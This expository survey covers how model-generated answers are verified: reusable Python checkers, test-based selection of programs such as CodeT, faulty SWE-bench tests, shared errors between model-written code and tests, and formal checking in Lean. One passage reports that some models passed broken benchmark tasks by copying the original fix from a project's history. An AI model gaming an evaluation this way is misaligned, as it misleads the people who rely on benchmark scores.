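A script can also run normally and return a wrong answer. *RePro* (2026), which describes a method for rewriting benchmark problems, gives an example that only a separate comparison caught. For contest questions, Ma and Zhang required at least six of eight programs to agree. This rule protects against isolated slips but not against a misreading that all eight share.

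### Searching for a reusable set of checks

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, looked for a small set of checks that could serve for a whole type of task, so that nobody would have to write a new script for each problem. Their method needs a collection of model answers already labelled right or wrong. It then searches for Python functions whose combined verdict matches those labels:

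1. A language model reads the task and some labelled answers and writes up to three starting sets of checks. Each check returns true or false, and a set normally accepts an answer only if all its checks return true.
2. The system gives each set a score. The score rises with the set's accuracy on the labelled answers and falls with the number of functions. There is a bonus for sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, and another for sets that judge more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones correctly.
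3. The system takes the highest-scoring set and shows a model some of its false acceptances and false rejections, up to ten of each. The model diagnoses what went wrong, and a second call writes up to three revised sets.
4. After 20 rounds, the system returns the most accurate set it has found, preferring a smaller one when the scores are close.

The measure of accuracy is *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checks accept. (Barkallah and colleagues used the same words for finding errors.) GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, wrote the answers, and five newer models took turns running the search. The table gives the best final set for each benchmark, and also what happened when GPT-4.1 could call that set on a draft before answering:

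| Benchmark | F1 of starting set | F1 of final set | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling outside services) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 34.7% | 51.7% |

The final sets had one to six functions each. The large rise on AIME is partly due to very low starting scores. The published figures are consistent with an F1 that averages the score for right answers and the score for wrong ones. On that measure, a verifier that rejected all 60 AIME answers would score 38.8, the same score that three of the five models started with.

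The final scores are probably too high as well, because they come from the best of several runs on the same 60 labelled answers that guided the search. With so few answers, the checks could easily fit them partly by chance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also applied the finished checks to answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the AIME set still scored 74.8. But the problems were the same, so this doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones.

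The AIME checks contain almost no mathematics. One compares the final answer with a "reference answer" held in a separate field. The others reject answers that state several different results or that look unfinished, for example because the word "try" appears twelve times or more. Someone choosing among candidate answers has no reference answer. In this system a language model fills in the fields, so the reference may be the model's own attempt at the problem, in which case the Python code only compares two attempts. One of the programming checks looks for comments containing words such as "probably" or "maybe", so a wrong program can pass it if its comments contain no such words.

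GPT-4.1's own answers improved less. On AIME, it solved four more problems out of 60, which could be chance. The largest gain was on IFBench, where instructions such as a word limit are easy to turn into code. This suggests that reusable checks work best when the requirement is mechanical.

### Choosing the program that passes most tests

When the candidates are programs and nobody has supplied tests, the usual procedure is as follows:

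1. A language model reads the problem and writes a number of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. A computer runs every candidate on every test, normally in isolation and with a time limit.
3. The selector counts how many tests each candidate passes and returns the candidate with the most passes.

If r(i, j) is 1 when candidate i passes test j and 0 when it fails, the score with M tests is

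score(i) = r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + … + r(i, M)

With 200 candidates and 100 tests, this takes 20,000 runs per problem. For short programs that is usually cheap compared with generating the candidates.

The selector doesn't require a candidate to pass every test, so it can tolerate some faulty ones. If a test has the wrong expected output and every candidate fails it, the ranking doesn't change. A faulty test does harm when a wrong candidate passes it and a right one fails. This is called a *toxic test*, and it moves the wrong candidate up the ranking.

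Developers differ over whether the model that writes the tests should see the program being tested. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model writes 16 programs for each problem while another writes 16 sets of tests from the problem description alone. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) shows the test writer each candidate program and pools the tests, so ten candidates with five tests each would all be run on the same 50 tests. A test writer that sees the program can aim at its likely weak points, but may also repeat its mistakes.

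### CodeT and agreement between programs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CODET*, considered both how many tests a candidate program passes and how many other candidates behave the same way. Their method, CodeT, had the same model write the programs and the tests. To get tests, they gave the model the problem, an empty function, a comment about checking correctness, and the beginning of a test to complete. They removed worked examples from the problem text so that the model couldn't copy real tests.

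CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. If a group S contains |Sx| programs and they pass |Sy| tests, its score is

f(S) = |Sx| × |Sy|

The method returns any program from the highest-scoring group. One of the paper's examples asks for the square of a number. There are four programs and five tests, two of which have the wrong expected output:

| Programs | f(1) = 1 | f(2) = 4 | f(0) = 0 | f(1) = 2 (wrong) | f(3) = 6 (wrong) | Tests passed | CodeT score |
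|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that square the number | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| One that doubles it | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| One that returns it unchanged | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Counting passes alone would choose the program that doubles the number. CodeT chooses one that squares it, because two programs agree on that behaviour.

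In a larger pool, a group of five programs that pass the same eight tests scores 40, and a group of three programs that pass the same twelve tests scores 36. The first group ranks higher, although its programs pass four fewer tests. One more program in the second group would raise its score to 48 and put it first. A correct program can be in either group, but the rule assumes that agreement among more programs makes up for passing fewer tests.

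Chen and colleagues state that this method assumes the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways, so two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are right and the other 80 all behave differently. The right group then beats a single wrong program even if that program passes 19 times as many tests. But if 30 of the wrong candidates share one misreading of the problem, the right group must pass more than one and a half times as many tests as that group to win. Shared mistakes also make majority voting stop improving, and the problem is worse here if the same model's tests contain the same misreading.

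The results were good for their time, but only on easier problems. The model was Codex (code-davinci-002), an early OpenAI system for writing code:

| Benchmark | Random candidate is right | CodeT's choice is right | Pool contains a right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
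| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

CodeT made about 42% of the improvement a perfect selector could have made on HumanEval, but about 4% on the APPS competition problems. The method is weakest on the problems where selection would help most, because a model that rarely solves a problem will also have trouble working out the right outputs for tests.

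Chen and colleagues also tried grouping programs by what they returned on the same test inputs, ignoring the tests' expected outputs, and choosing from the largest group. This method reached 55.1% on HumanEval, about eleven points below CodeT. The expected outputs evidently carried useful information, even though the same model had written both the tests and the programs.

Recent work again selects programs by agreement, without expected outputs, but uses better ways to check whether programs behave alike. Cho and Wang (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, first discard candidates that fail the examples in the problem. They then group the rest by behaviour using *symbolic execution*, which follows a program with unknowns in place of particular inputs, to determine whether two programs can differ within set limits. With ten candidates per problem,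 choosing from the largest group raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compares the candidates' behaviour when they run and needs no further calls to a language model. Neither method generates expected outputs, which could be wrong. Both still depend on correct programs outnumbering any one kind of wrong program, and Cho and Wang warn that models can produce many programs with the same mistake.

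### How many tests to write

One remedy for unreliable tests is to write more of them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*. (They are a different team from the Ma and Zhang who studied majority votes.) For each problem in HumanEval Plus, one model wrote 200 programs and a second model wrote 100 unit tests. Each unit test contained several inputs with their expected outputs, and a program passed only if it produced every expected output. The selector returned the program that passed the most unit tests.

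Ma and colleagues found that using more tests improved the selection of programs with every model they tried as a test writer. With GPT-4o writing the tests, they report a gain of 11 points for programs by the small model Llama3-8B and 5 points for those by the larger Llama3-70B. Gemma-2-27B's tests were much worse than Llama3.1-70B's when each model wrote one test, but about as good when each wrote 100. Ma and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tests were more varied and so covered more of what could go wrong. With one pairing of models, adding more candidate programs made the selection worse.

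To study difficulty, they set aside the problems with no right candidate and sorted the rest into five groups by how often the candidates were right. Extra tests helped most on the harder groups, partly because even a random choice does well where nearly every candidate is right. They also trained a small classifier to predict difficulty and used it to give harder problems a larger share of a fixed total number of tests. This added at most about half a point on MBPP Plus, so writing the same number of tests for every problem works nearly as well.

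Ma and colleagues then trained a small test writer, CodeRM-8B. Llama3.1-70B wrote the training tests, and the researchers ran each one on a known right solution. They kept the tests that this solution passed and dropped those that failed to reject wrong programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each method of selection:

| Candidates and benchmark | Random candidate | CodeT | Most passes, Llama3.1-70B tests | Most passes, CodeRM-8B tests |
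|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, HumanEval Plus | 53.6 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval Plus | 83.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 34.8 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.2 |

Because Llama3.1-70B also wrote CodeT's tests in this comparison, with the same amount of computation, CodeT's lower scores must come from the form of the tests or the way it counted them. Passing a test may be more informative when the program must get several outputs right at once.

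The gains are small on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are harder. This is consistent with the finding that tests help most on hard problems, because that finding covers only problems where at least one candidate was right. A benchmark's overall score also includes problems where no candidate was right, and tests cannot help with those. The expected outputs are presumably also harder to get right on LiveCodeBench.

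The researchers also counted both kinds of mistake on HumanEval Plus, for single unit tests and for 100 tests combined:

| Test writer | Right programs rejected, one test | Right programs rejected, 100 tests | Wrong programs accepted, one test | Wrong programs accepted, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.1% | 30.6% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 34.5% | 26.0% | 11.1% | 17.2% |
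| CodeRM-8B | 38.6% | 22.7% | 11.2% | 16.5% |

A single model-written test rejected more than a third of the correct programs, whichever model wrote it. Combining 100 tests reduced these false rejections but increased false acceptances, probably because a program with an error in a rare case fails only the few tests that reach that case and still passes most of the 100. Overall accuracy still rose, from 69.6% to 80.5% with CodeRM-8B's tests.

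Ma and colleagues expect the improvement from adding tests to level off once there are enough tests. They worked only with short Python functions, where a test is easy to write and quick to run.

### Faults in tests that people wrote

Tests from working software projects might be safer to rely on, because experienced developers wrote and use them. The best evidence on their quality comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real changes to open-source software. A model sees the project and a description of the problem but not the tests. Its fix passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking those that already did.

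OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove the faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

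In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One task was to make a tool that diagrams Python programs take account of type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't ask for. A SymPy task described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three, so models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

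The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't review. Because OpenAI looked at failures, it was also bound to find mostly tests that wrongly reject correct fixes. Tests that accept bad fixes would tend to be in the tasks that o3 solved every time.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people had checked that its tests were relevant and gave stable results. The recommendation lasted until July 2026, five months later, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect each project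 then examined them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

Many of the faults were the same kinds as before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so a program that followed the instructions failed. But this audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. The agents may be worse than the engineers at noticing what a test leaves out.

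Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on all the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the total are both broken and passed. Weak tests account for some of these passes. A model can also guess an unstated detail from nearby code or remember it from training. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the right solution from a project's recorded history, which would satisfy even an unreasonable test. A pass on a broken task may show only that the candidate resembles the original fix.

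Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its finding on SWE-bench Pro without saying which tasks it judged broken, so outsiders can't check those judgments or remove the tasks. OpenAI's models were among those that failed the tasks, so the company has some interest in blaming the tests.

According to OpenAI, tests from real projects are often too strict because developers write them to confirm one particular change that they can already see. They work well enough for that purpose, and tests that already pass can still catch a fix that breaks something else. But choosing among several fixes for a new bug also requires tests of the new behaviour that every correct fix would pass, and these usually don't exist until somebody has written a fix.

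## Why model-written tests repeat the model's mistakes

When nobody has written tests for the new behaviour, a developer can ask a model for them, often the same model that wrote the program. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from a to b, including both ends. The model takes this to mean the numbers strictly between a and b, and writes:

```python
def count_numbers(a, b):
    return b - a - 1

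assert count_numbers(3, 7) == 3
```

The numbers from 3 to 7 are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the right answer is 5. The test expects 3, so the faulty program, which returns 3, passes, and a correct program, which returns 5, fails. The computer ran both programs correctly, and the mistake is in the test oracle. This is a *shared error*, in which the candidate and the check contain the same mistake, so they agree and the mistake goes unnoticed.

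More tests based on the same misreading would make things worse. Whenever a is less than b, the two readings give answers that differ by 2, so a test with the correct expected output would expose the faulty program. When the expected output comes from the wrong reading, each extra test is another toxic test and widens the wrong program's lead in a selector that counts passes.

The model may misread the task twice, once when writing the program and once when writing the test. This can happen because the wording is ambiguous or because the model has a habit from its training data, such as leaving out the end of a range because Python's `range(3, 7)` stops at 6. Either cause is still present when the model writes the test, even in a new conversation.

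The model may also copy a mistake from the program into the tests. If it can see the code while writing tests, it can get an expected output by working out what the code returns, which is often easier than working out what the task requires. The test then repeats a mistake that the model might not have made again independently. Hiding the program prevents this copying but doesn't correct a misreading of the task.

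### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a faulty program in view weakens a model's tests. They used five models and three benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks draw on 139 Python libraries. They prepared the faulty programs as follows:

1. Each model wrote ten programs for each task from the description alone.
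2. The researchers ran these on the benchmark's own tests. They kept programs that returned a wrong output and dropped those that crashed.
3. They discarded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. From the rest they kept one per task, the one that failed the fewest.

The models then wrote tests, with or without seeing the faulty program. They could repair tests that didn't compile, but they couldn't change an expected output to make a test pass.

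Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish *triggering* a fault from *detecting* it. The median program described earlier always returns a single middle item, so any test with the input 1, 2, 3, 4 triggers its fault by producing a wrong output. Only a test that expects 2.5 detects the fault.

Tests written from the task alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. In the second case, the researchers recreated an ordinary session with a coding assistant: the model received a request for a program, the faulty program appeared as its own reply, and the user then asked for tests. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each model lost in this and four other set-ups, compared with writing tests from the task alone:

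| Model | Task and faulty program together | Summarize the program first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Tests requested after the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

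In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. In chain-of-verification, it drafts the tests and then questions its own draft. Neither made up for the faulty program. (The paper gives averages of 13.4 points for chain-of-thought and 11.7 for the session, each about a point below the mean of these figures, so there may be a misprint.) GPT-5-mini, which reasoned before answering, lost about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which didn't.

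When a model could see the program, removing the task description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The models evidently relied more on the code than on the description to work out what the code should do.

A developer would not have noticed the problem from the usual measures of test quality. *Line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was between about 95% and 99% in every set-up except the one where the model saw only the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the task alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Tests written from the task alone often triggered the fewest faults of any set-up, although they detected the most. The other set-ups must therefore have detected fewer faults largely because of their expected outputs. Konstantinou and colleagues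 didn't check each wrong expected output against what the faulty program returned, so some may be mistakes unrelated to the program's fault.

The 25% and the 14% depend heavily on how the researchers chose the faults. They left out the obvious ones and used the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, so a model's tests would presumably catch more of its ordinary mistakes. Their filter would also have removed the counting program above, which is wrong on almost every input. The experiment is therefore much more informative about faults in rare cases than about misreadings of a whole task. Most of the models were also their developers' smaller, cheaper versions.

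### An older experiment with easier faults

The comparison between the two percentages is fairer, since both sets of tests faced the same faults, but its size may also depend on which faults they were. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, picked faulty programs at random from those that models had written. They tried eleven models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. A test counted as right if the benchmark's correct program passed it. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks:

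| What the model saw | Tests that were right | Faulty programs caught by a right test |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Task and correct program | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Task and faulty program | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct program alone | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Faulty program alone | 47.0% | 42.1% |

Adding a correct program to the task improved the accuracy of the tests by 1.5 points, and adding a faulty one reduced it by 25. Developers who ask for tests rarely know whether their program is correct. But the share of faulty programs that the tests caught fell by less than six points, probably because one correct test is enough to catch a program that fails on many inputs. This doesn't help much if a selector ranks candidate programs by how many tests they pass, because correct programs can still fail the many wrong tests.

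Nearly all the wrong tests had the wrong expected output. When GPT-4 had the task description, at least 96.8% of its wrong HumanEval tests had a correct input but an incorrect expected output. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency with GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 (*Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*). Of the errors in these models' test suites, 64% were failed assertions, where the test runs but the code's output doesn't match the expected one.

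Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that the tests copied the program's mistakes. Of the tests written from a faulty program alone, 34.8% passed on that program, while 26.3% of the tests written from a correct program passed on the faulty one. A test can also pass because the faulty program happens to work on that input, so the difference between the two figures is a better guide to copying than the 34.8% itself.

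On average, faulty code misled models less when they had written it themselves. Tests written alongside correct code were more accurate than tests written alongside faulty code by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. This gap varied widely between models. On HumanEval, Llama 3's gap was 76.2 points with other code and 31.4 with its own, while StarCoder's was 18.2 with other code and 41.1 with its own.

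The gap measures only how much the tests depend on the code the model sees. A model that has misread the task may write much the same wrong tests whichever program it sees, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that models can safely test their own work.

The effect also appeared in code from real projects, but the evidence is limited. Tests caught 13.5% of the bugs when models wrote them from repaired code and 7.1% when models wrote them from the buggy code. Huang and colleagues tried 993 tasks, but these figures cover only 41 because the models wrote no correct tests from either version for most of the tasks.

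### Coding skill and testing skill

Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model codes and how much a faulty program lowers the quality of the model's tests. Better models should make fewer mistakes in both programs and tests, but their tests may get worse by just as much when the program is faulty.

Much of the same team later built UnLeakedTestbench, a set of 3,909 real Python functions with many branches and no published tests that a model could have memorized. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave twelve open models each function's source code and asked for tests. The models' shares of correct tests correlated at 0.79 with their scores on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of writing programs. In a simple linear fit, those scores would account for about 62% of the variation between the models in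 test correctness.

This correlation suggests that a model that codes badly usually can't make up for it by writing good tests. It compares whole models, though, so it doesn't show that any one model fails at coding and testing on the same tasks. The models were small, the largest with 33 billion parameters, and the functions were hard for them. According to the paper's results table, only 12.7% of the models' first tests were right, although its abstract gives an accuracy of 41.3%.

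*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of shared blind spots. In the study, models wrote 50 tests for each of many contest problems. The models' programs passed these tests easily, but on problems with published official tests, they did much worse on the official tests than on the models' own.

They also took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a website with its own judging system. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench takes its expected outputs from correct programs, so its tests probably missed these errors because their inputs never triggered them.

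Test suites built mainly with models missed far more of the faults in human-written programs than in model-written ones. When Ma and colleagues mapped which tests each wrong program failed, the models' errors were clustered and the human errors were widely spread. A selector that only chooses among a model's candidates doesn't need to catch typically human mistakes, but the clustering can still mislead it, because many candidates may fail in the same way and make the same wrong answer look right. The true miss rate on model-written faults may also be higher than the measured one, since researchers can count only the faults that some other check has exposed.

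### Independent programmers also fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. The vote is reliable if the versions fail independently, because two versions then rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used 27 versions written by different programmers and ran each on a million random test cases, according to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014). The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on substantially more tests than independence would predict. Jack Ganssle, the editor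 of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes their conclusion that independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for the problem they used. Supporters of multiversion programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarizes theoretical work that traces the effect to inputs that are hard for everyone, which make versions fail together no matter how separately people write them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that programmers with similar training or reference materials tend to misinterpret a specification in the same way. The 27 programmers were different people, but a program and a test written by one language model come from the same training, so they probably share more mistakes.

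Several versions of a program can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated, as Hatton showed in work cited by *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Model-written tests can likewise help when the same model wrote the programs, as CodeT's results on HumanEval show.

### Hiding the program or changing the model

The easiest remedy is to have the model write the tests before the program exists, or at least without seeing it, and both experiments above support this. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried weakening the descriptions of the MBPP tasks. Tests written from these still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the faulty program in view, so a poor description isn't a good reason to show the model the code.

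The test writer in that experiment worked in a new conversation that contained only the task. This separation matters because writing the tests first may not be enough. If a model wrote the tests and then the program in the same conversation, a wrong expected output could presumably influence the program in the same way.

Hiding the program from the model doesn't correct any misreading of the task, and three-quarters of the hard faults still went undetected. Models that could see the code were also often better at triggering its faults. A developer could use one model call to write test inputs with the program in view, and another that sees only the task to write the expected outputs. Neither experiment tested this arrangement.

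Having a different model write the tests removes habits peculiar to one model, but both models still read the same ambiguous wording and have probably learned from much of the same public code. Huang and colleagues' result on other models' code suggests that if the second model can see the program, it may be even easier to mislead than the model that wrote it. The second model is therefore likely to help most when it is given only the task, not the program.

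The direct evidence for having a different model write the tests is weak. Konstantinou and colleagues leave this to future work, and different models tend to make similar errors, which suggests that the gain may be modest. A proper experiment would have two equally good models write tests for their own and each other's programs, without seeing the programs. Without that control, a second model may do better only because it is stronger.

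### Reference programs and general properties

A developer can also avoid asking a model for expected outputs. A *brute-force reference program* solves small cases in the most direct way available, however slowly, and its outputs become the expected ones. For the counting task, it could go through the numbers one by one:

```python
def count_slow(a, b):
    return sum(1 for n in range(a, b + 1))   # count_slow(3, 7) gives 5
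```

If a candidate mistakenly uses the formula b − a, it returns 4 for (3, 7), and comparing it with the reference program exposes the error. But a model that has misread the task would write the reference program with `range(a + 1, b)`, which gives 3, the same result as a candidate based on that misreading. A reference program protects against errors in a clever method or in mental arithmetic, but not against a misreading that both programs share. Because it is slow, it also can't check for faults that appear only with very large inputs.

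*Rethinking Verification* gives a sense of the best result one could hope for, because its experiments took expected outputs from a program already known to be correct. On problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, 50 tests written entirely by a model caught every known faulty submission for 11.3% of the problems. Tests that paired random inputs with the correct program's outputs did so for 23.4%. Correct outputs may not explain the whole improvement, since the inputs also differed and the researchers had to discard many invalid model-written tests.

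Even with perfect expected outputs, adding inputs soon brought little. A hundred random inputs per problem caught about 83% of the faulty AtCoder submissions, and the curve was flattening. Ma and colleagues explain this by the overlap between tests. If p is the average chance that one test catches a fault, and ρ is the average correlation between the tests' successes, the share of faults caught approaches

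1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the chance of catching an error levels off at 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, however many tests one adds. A hundred independent tests with the same p would almost always catch it. The formula is an approximation that assumes p and ρ stay constant, but it shows why tests with similar inputs add little.

Ma and colleagues got better results by using human work. Their method, SAGA, has a model analyze correct human solutions and compare failed submissions with their corrected versions, then write test inputs that target the differences. It caught about 94% of the faulty submissions with 50 tests. A new problem has no human submissions to analyze, so a selector could rarely use the full method.

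Another way to avoid writing expected outputs is to test *general properties*, which must hold for every input. A sorting program, for instance, must return the same items it received, in sorted order. The test doesn't require the sorted list in advance, so it can use as many inputs as time allows, and the model has no expected outputs to get wrong.

Such a test can catch only errors that violate the property it checks. For the counting task, raising b by one should raise the answer by one. The correct program and the faulty one both satisfy this property, so testing it doesn't reveal the fault. A more demanding property is that splitting the range should leave the total unchanged, so the count from 3 to 7 should equal the count from 3 to 5 plus the count from 6 to 7. The correct program gives 5 for the whole range and 3 + 2 for the two parts. The faulty one gives 3 for the whole range but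 1 + 0 for the parts, so it fails the test.

But a model that misreads the task as leaving out both ends would write a different property, that the count from 3 to 7 equals the count from 3 to 5, plus the count from 5 to 7, plus one for the 5 in the middle. The faulty program satisfies this property and the correct one doesn't. So the same misreading can lead to a wrong property as well as a wrong expected output. Konstantinou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied tests with particular expected outputs, so their figures don't measure how much properties would help.

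### Information from outside the model

The remaining shared error is misreading the task, and catching it requires information from outside the model's own reading. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a case from a satellite catalogue. Two ways of checking the data imported the same constants, so both used the same meaning for each status code. Those meanings were wrong because someone had inferred them from the values in the data and assumed that the docking and attachment codes described an object's location. A second pass, which included reading the catalogue's published definition of each code, revealed the errors.

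For a programming task, the equivalent is to check the documentation, ask the person who set the task, or use the examples they supplied. A single example showing that (3, 7) should give 5 would show that both the counting program and its test are wrong. But such examples are usually few and simple, so they are better at exposing a misreading of the whole task than a fault in a rare case.

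## Formal proof as the check

Before Lean can check an ordinary mathematical answer, someone has to translate the problem into Lean's language. A model that does this can misread the problem, just as a model writing tests can.

### From an answer to a checked proof

The usual procedure for one candidate answer has four steps:

1. A language model translates the problem and the candidate together into a Lean statement, which claims that this answer is the right one. Researchers call this kind of machine translation *autoformalization*.
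2. Lean *type-checks* the statement. This confirms that every symbol has a meaning and that the parts fit together, so that the statement doesn't, for example, add a number to a set.
3. A *prover*, usually another language model, searches for a proof of the statement.
4. The kernel checks any proof that the prover writes.

A selector repeats this for each candidate and prefers those with a proof. It must also screen every submission for steps that skip the proof, such as the placeholder `sorry`. The possible outcomes mean different things:

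| Outcome | What it says about the Lean statement | What it says about the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The statement doesn't type-check | It is not well formed | Nothing, because the translation failed |
| The statement type-checks | It is well formed, but may be true or false | Nothing yet |
| The kernel accepts a proof | It is true | The answer is right, if the translation is faithful |
| The search ends without a proof | It may be true or false | Nothing certain |
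| The kernel accepts a proof of the negation | It is false | The answer is wrong, if the translation is faithful |

The false statement 1 + 1 = 3 type-checks in Lean because both sides are numbers and can be compared. Type-checking a statement, like checking a sentence's grammar, shows only that it is well formed.

Failing to find a proof does not show that a statement is false, because even the best provers miss some true statements. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested 14 models on two samples of 50 statements that people had already written in Lean. Each model could try up to 32 times, reading Lean's error messages between attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on competition problems, proving 92%, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best on statements that depend on newly introduced definitions, proving 86%. If all the statements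 were provable, a selector that treated "no proof found" as "wrong" would have wrongly rejected four statements in the first sample and seven in the second, even with the best model for each.

To reject a candidate with certainty, the prover has to prove the negation, that the answer is wrong. Sometimes it finds a proof of neither the original statement nor its negation, and then Lean provides no information about the candidate.

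### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest positive integer divisible by both 4 and 6. The right answer is 12, but one candidate says 24. The model translates the candidate as follows:

```lean
theorem answer_24 : 0 < 24 ∧ 4 ∣ 24 ∧ 6 ∣ 24 := by decide
```

The formal statement is that 24 is positive and that 4 and 6 both divide it. Lean proves this by calculation, using the command `decide`, and the kernel accepts the proof. The statement is true, but the translation left out the word "smallest", so Lean has proved a different claim from the one in the question, and the result is a false acceptance.

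A faithful translation adds that no smaller number will do:

```lean
theorem answer_24_smallest : (0 < 24 ∧ 4 ∣ 24 ∧ 6 ∣ 24) ∧
    ∀ n : Nat, 0 < n → 4 ∣ n → 6 ∣ n → 24 ≤ n := by sorry
```

The second line is the claim that every positive n divisible by 4 and 6 is at least 24, which is false because 12 is divisible by both. The statement still type-checks with `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover can prove the negation using n = 12 as a counterexample, which would properly eliminate the candidate.

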